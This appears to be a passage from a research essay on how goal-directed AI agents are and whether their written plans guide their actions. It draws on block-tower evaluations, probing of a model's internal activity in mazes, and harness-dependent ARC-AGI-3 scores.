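When SIMA 2 was told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it wrote that this meant the red house down the street, and then went there. The reasoning seems to have determined the route. But SIMA 2 learned to write such reasoning from examples in which Gemini Pro had added plausible reasons to recordings of people playing successfully, and these weren't necessarily the players' own reasons. This training could produce an agent that explains its actions well whether or not the explanations affect what it does.

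SIMA 2 takes its earlier reasoning as an input when it chooses later actions, and reinforcement learning would have favoured reasoning that led to success, so the written reasoning could affect what the agent does. If SIMA 2 were told to go to the red house, a researcher could test this by changing "red" to "blue" in the reasoning but not in the instruction. If it still went to the red house, the written plan would not have been guiding it.

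A model can state a good plan and not follow it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked models to build towers from blocks of unknown height. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, remarked that it should probably take several measurements, then went on without doing so and built a worse tower than it could have. In another run, on a slightly different task, the same model measured the two tallest-looking blocks four times each and built the best possible tower. The model was evidently able to take repeated measurements, but its remark alone wouldn't have predicted whether it would.

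### Measuring how fully a model uses its abilities

Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities and resources for a given goal. Their measure is

GD = (R_agent − R_random) / (R_best − R_random),

where R_agent is the model's average result, R_random is the result of random actions and R_best is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. A model with limited abilities can therefore still score 1.

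The difficulty is estimating R_best. Each measurement of a block has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, and averaging several measurements reduces it. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimated a height when that was its only task. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of that size and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random pairs average 15 cm and this simulated builder averages 18 cm. A model whose towers average 17 cm has a score of (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or about 0.67. (These heights are invented.)

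The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on tasks with three to five blocks. Most scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

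In the task closest to a blocked route, the model builds a tower of 15 blocks, which collapses at a preset height. The model can then rebuild it or give up. Willingness to rebuild mostly matched the other results, except among the Gemini models. But a model could also rebuild because it tends to repeat whatever it did last. Everitt and colleagues raise this problem about a related measure, the number of times a model measures a block. They write that this count doesn't separate habitual from deliberate behaviour, because language models sometimes get stuck in loops.

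Another task replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserted irrelevant Wikipedia text. No model built its towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as separate tests of their abilities suggested they could. Ongoing disruption tests persistence better than a single collapse does, because the right next move depends on what has just gone wrong.

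A model can score low for reasons other than weak commitment to the goal. It may fail to see how the steps fit together, or it may have been trained to keep answers short, which conflicts with measuring a block ten times. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's replies. A perfect score of 1 would show only that a model used its abilities well, which a set of effective habits could also achieve.

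### Looking for a plan in the activity

Arghal and colleagues looked for GPT-OSS-20B's plans in its internal activity as well as its behaviour. Besides the mazes with keys, they ran the model ten times in each of 300 ordinary mazes of different sizes and wall densities. The share of its moves that were on a shortest path fell as the mazes got larger and had denser walls. Mirroring or rotating a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. A simple habit such as preferring to go right can't explain these results.

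The classifiers reconstructed the maze from the model's activity by predicting the content of every square. A small neural network was right for about 70% of squares, and up to 75.7% in 11-by-11 mazes, where a linear classifier was right for 39.1%. The network had 1,024 hidden units and was much larger than the 160-parameter probes in the Sokoban study, so it may have computed more of the layout itself instead of reading it from the model's activity. It placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but it recovered the walls poorly.

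The decoded map is weakest on walls, which an agent needs to know about to plan a detour. Among moves that were wrong in the real maze, 88% were right on the decoded map when walls were sparse, but only 37% in the densest mazes. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one, so the model must have used information that the map lacked. More moves fitted when Arghal and colleagues allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, though this also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

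They then trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so it couldn't use one predicted move to guess the next. The results below are for the best version.

| Activity recorded | First move correct | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model's written reasoning | 41.5% | First five moves all correct in 7.3% of cases |
| After the reasoning | 66.5% | Better than before reasoning up to four moves, worse from the fifth |

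Random guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries, but that rate is easy to beat. Paths often continue in the same direction, and a decoder given only the goal's rough location would do much better than chance. The activity contains some information about the route ahead, though far less than the clear, connected plans in the Sokoban network.

After the model reasoned, its next move was easier to read from its activity, but more distant moves were harder to read. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model turns from the layout to the immediate choice. Another possibility is that the longer plan is by then in the written reasoning, where the model can look it up, so its activity doesn't need to hold it. The text would then be part of the planning rather than a narration added for the reader. Settling this would require editing both the written reasoning and the activity.

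These results come from one model. Arghal and colleagues let it see the whole maze, in part because language-model agents, including leading ones, backtracked needlessly in partly hidden mazes.

### Games that don't state the goal

XLand agents receive their goal as an input, and the models in the maze and block studies received theirs in the instructions. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a collection of puzzle games in which the agent has to find out what counts as winning. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. A language model is told in its prompt that it is playing a game and has to win, but not how to win. It has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting, whereas AdA faced hidden rules but knew its goal.

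The designers also left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, including pictures of keys, which reduces the chance that a familiar object suggests a familiar method. Apart from some easy opening levels, they rejected any level that random play solved more than once in 10,000 tries, so undirected activity won't get an agent far.

Eventual success earns little if it takes too long. If a typical successful person needs h actions for a level and the agent needs a, its score for that level is

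[min(1.15, h/a)]².

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. In practice, ARC Prize stops a language model after about five times as many actions as the person took. Later levels count for more because they combine lessons from earlier ones.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

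XLand gives agents their goal as part of the input, whereas here the agent has to discover it. If a researcher found a representation of the winning condition inside the network, it couldn't simply be a copy of the input, because nobody had supplied that condition. But early exploration becomes harder to interpret. Until the agent has some idea of how to win, it can't choose objects by whether they would help, so even an excellent planner may start by trying things. It is more useful to compare the agent's behaviour before and after it has completed a level. If it then leaves irrelevant objects alone and uses the others in new ways to get the same result, the goal it discovered is guiding its choice of means.

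Prior knowledge remains a problem for these tests. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, Gemini 3 used the right colour codes on an earlier ARC test although the prompt didn't contain them, which suggests that ARC puzzles were in its training data. The foundation keeps most of the new games private for this reason. A developer could still train a model on many similar games, and readers can't tell from a score alone whether that happened.

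### The same model with a different memory

When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, according to the April revision of the ARC Prize Foundation's paper. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for OpenAI's newest model, and 99.9% for the same model with a different harness. A harness is the software that passes each screen to the model, sends the model's actions to the game and determines how much of its history the model can access.

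| Model | Games | What the harness preserves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | The model's previous replies | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Private reasoning and a summary of older history | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum reasoning | Private | Notes that the model chooses to keep | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, reasoning set to "none" | Private | Reasoning state and compacted history | 96.7% |
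| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | Private | Reasoning state and compacted history | 99.9% |

Scores on public and private games aren't comparable, because the public ones are easier. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the private games, since the harnesses differed.

OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6 Sol describes how an agent with poor memory can look aimless. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. The model thought for a long time about each action and made little progress. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older history, the model followed more coherent strategies and its score nearly tripled.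 OpenAI has an interest in a high score, and it doesn't give separate figures for the two changes.

The 2021 agent also had to work out again at every step how its goal related to the scene. Both tests of GPT-5.6 Sol used the same network, so we can measure how much starting over hurts its performance. An agent that drops a promising approach may have lost its record of that approach even though the goal is still in its prompt.

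Astra's results are harder to explain by preserved reasoning alone. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's reasoning state and compacts long conversations. With reasoning set to "none", there should have been little reasoning to preserve, yet the score was 96.7%. The compacted history may have made the difference, but ARC Prize doesn't test the two features separately.

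Despite the gap, the model contributes to the persistence, because the Provider Adapter harness contains no strategy for the games and preserves only what comes from the model's own play. Persistence over hundreds of moves seems to need both a model that can work out a plan and a record that lasts long enough for the model to follow that plan. Other harnesses add human knowledge. One that researchers built after seeing a few of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another.

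More recently, Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, claimed a score of 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. This is a vendor's figure for its own product. Scores also depend on which games are used, because the ARC Prize Foundation has released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration even when they succeeded, but it now finds that leading models play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics. This efficiency rules out careless exploration, but well-trained habits could still explain it, as in the invented example of tossing and placing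 slabs.

Astra's notes offer a way to investigate this. In one game it recorded an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, such as extending one to length 3 and then retracting the other to length 2. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote a program to get through a maze, added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. These are the clearest published examples of such an agent writing down how it plans to reach a goal and checking that plan. However, ARC Prize presents selected cases and doesn't count how often Astra revises a plan after a prediction fails.

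A researcher could test how Astra uses its notes by editing one between two moves. Changing one step of the plan would show whether Astra follows its notes or corrects them from what it sees. Changing the recorded winning condition would show whether Astra adjusts its use of the other objects to match. To test a blocked route, the researcher could disable one mechanism halfway through a level that has a second solution, and see whether Astra replaces only the affected steps or starts exploring from scratch. These tests would examine written plans much as the interventions in the Sokoban and maze networks examined internal ones. They need the standard harness, where the notes are visible. Astra plays best with the Provider Adapter, but its plans are hardest to examine in that setup because the adapter carries forward a reasoning state that ARC Prize can't read.
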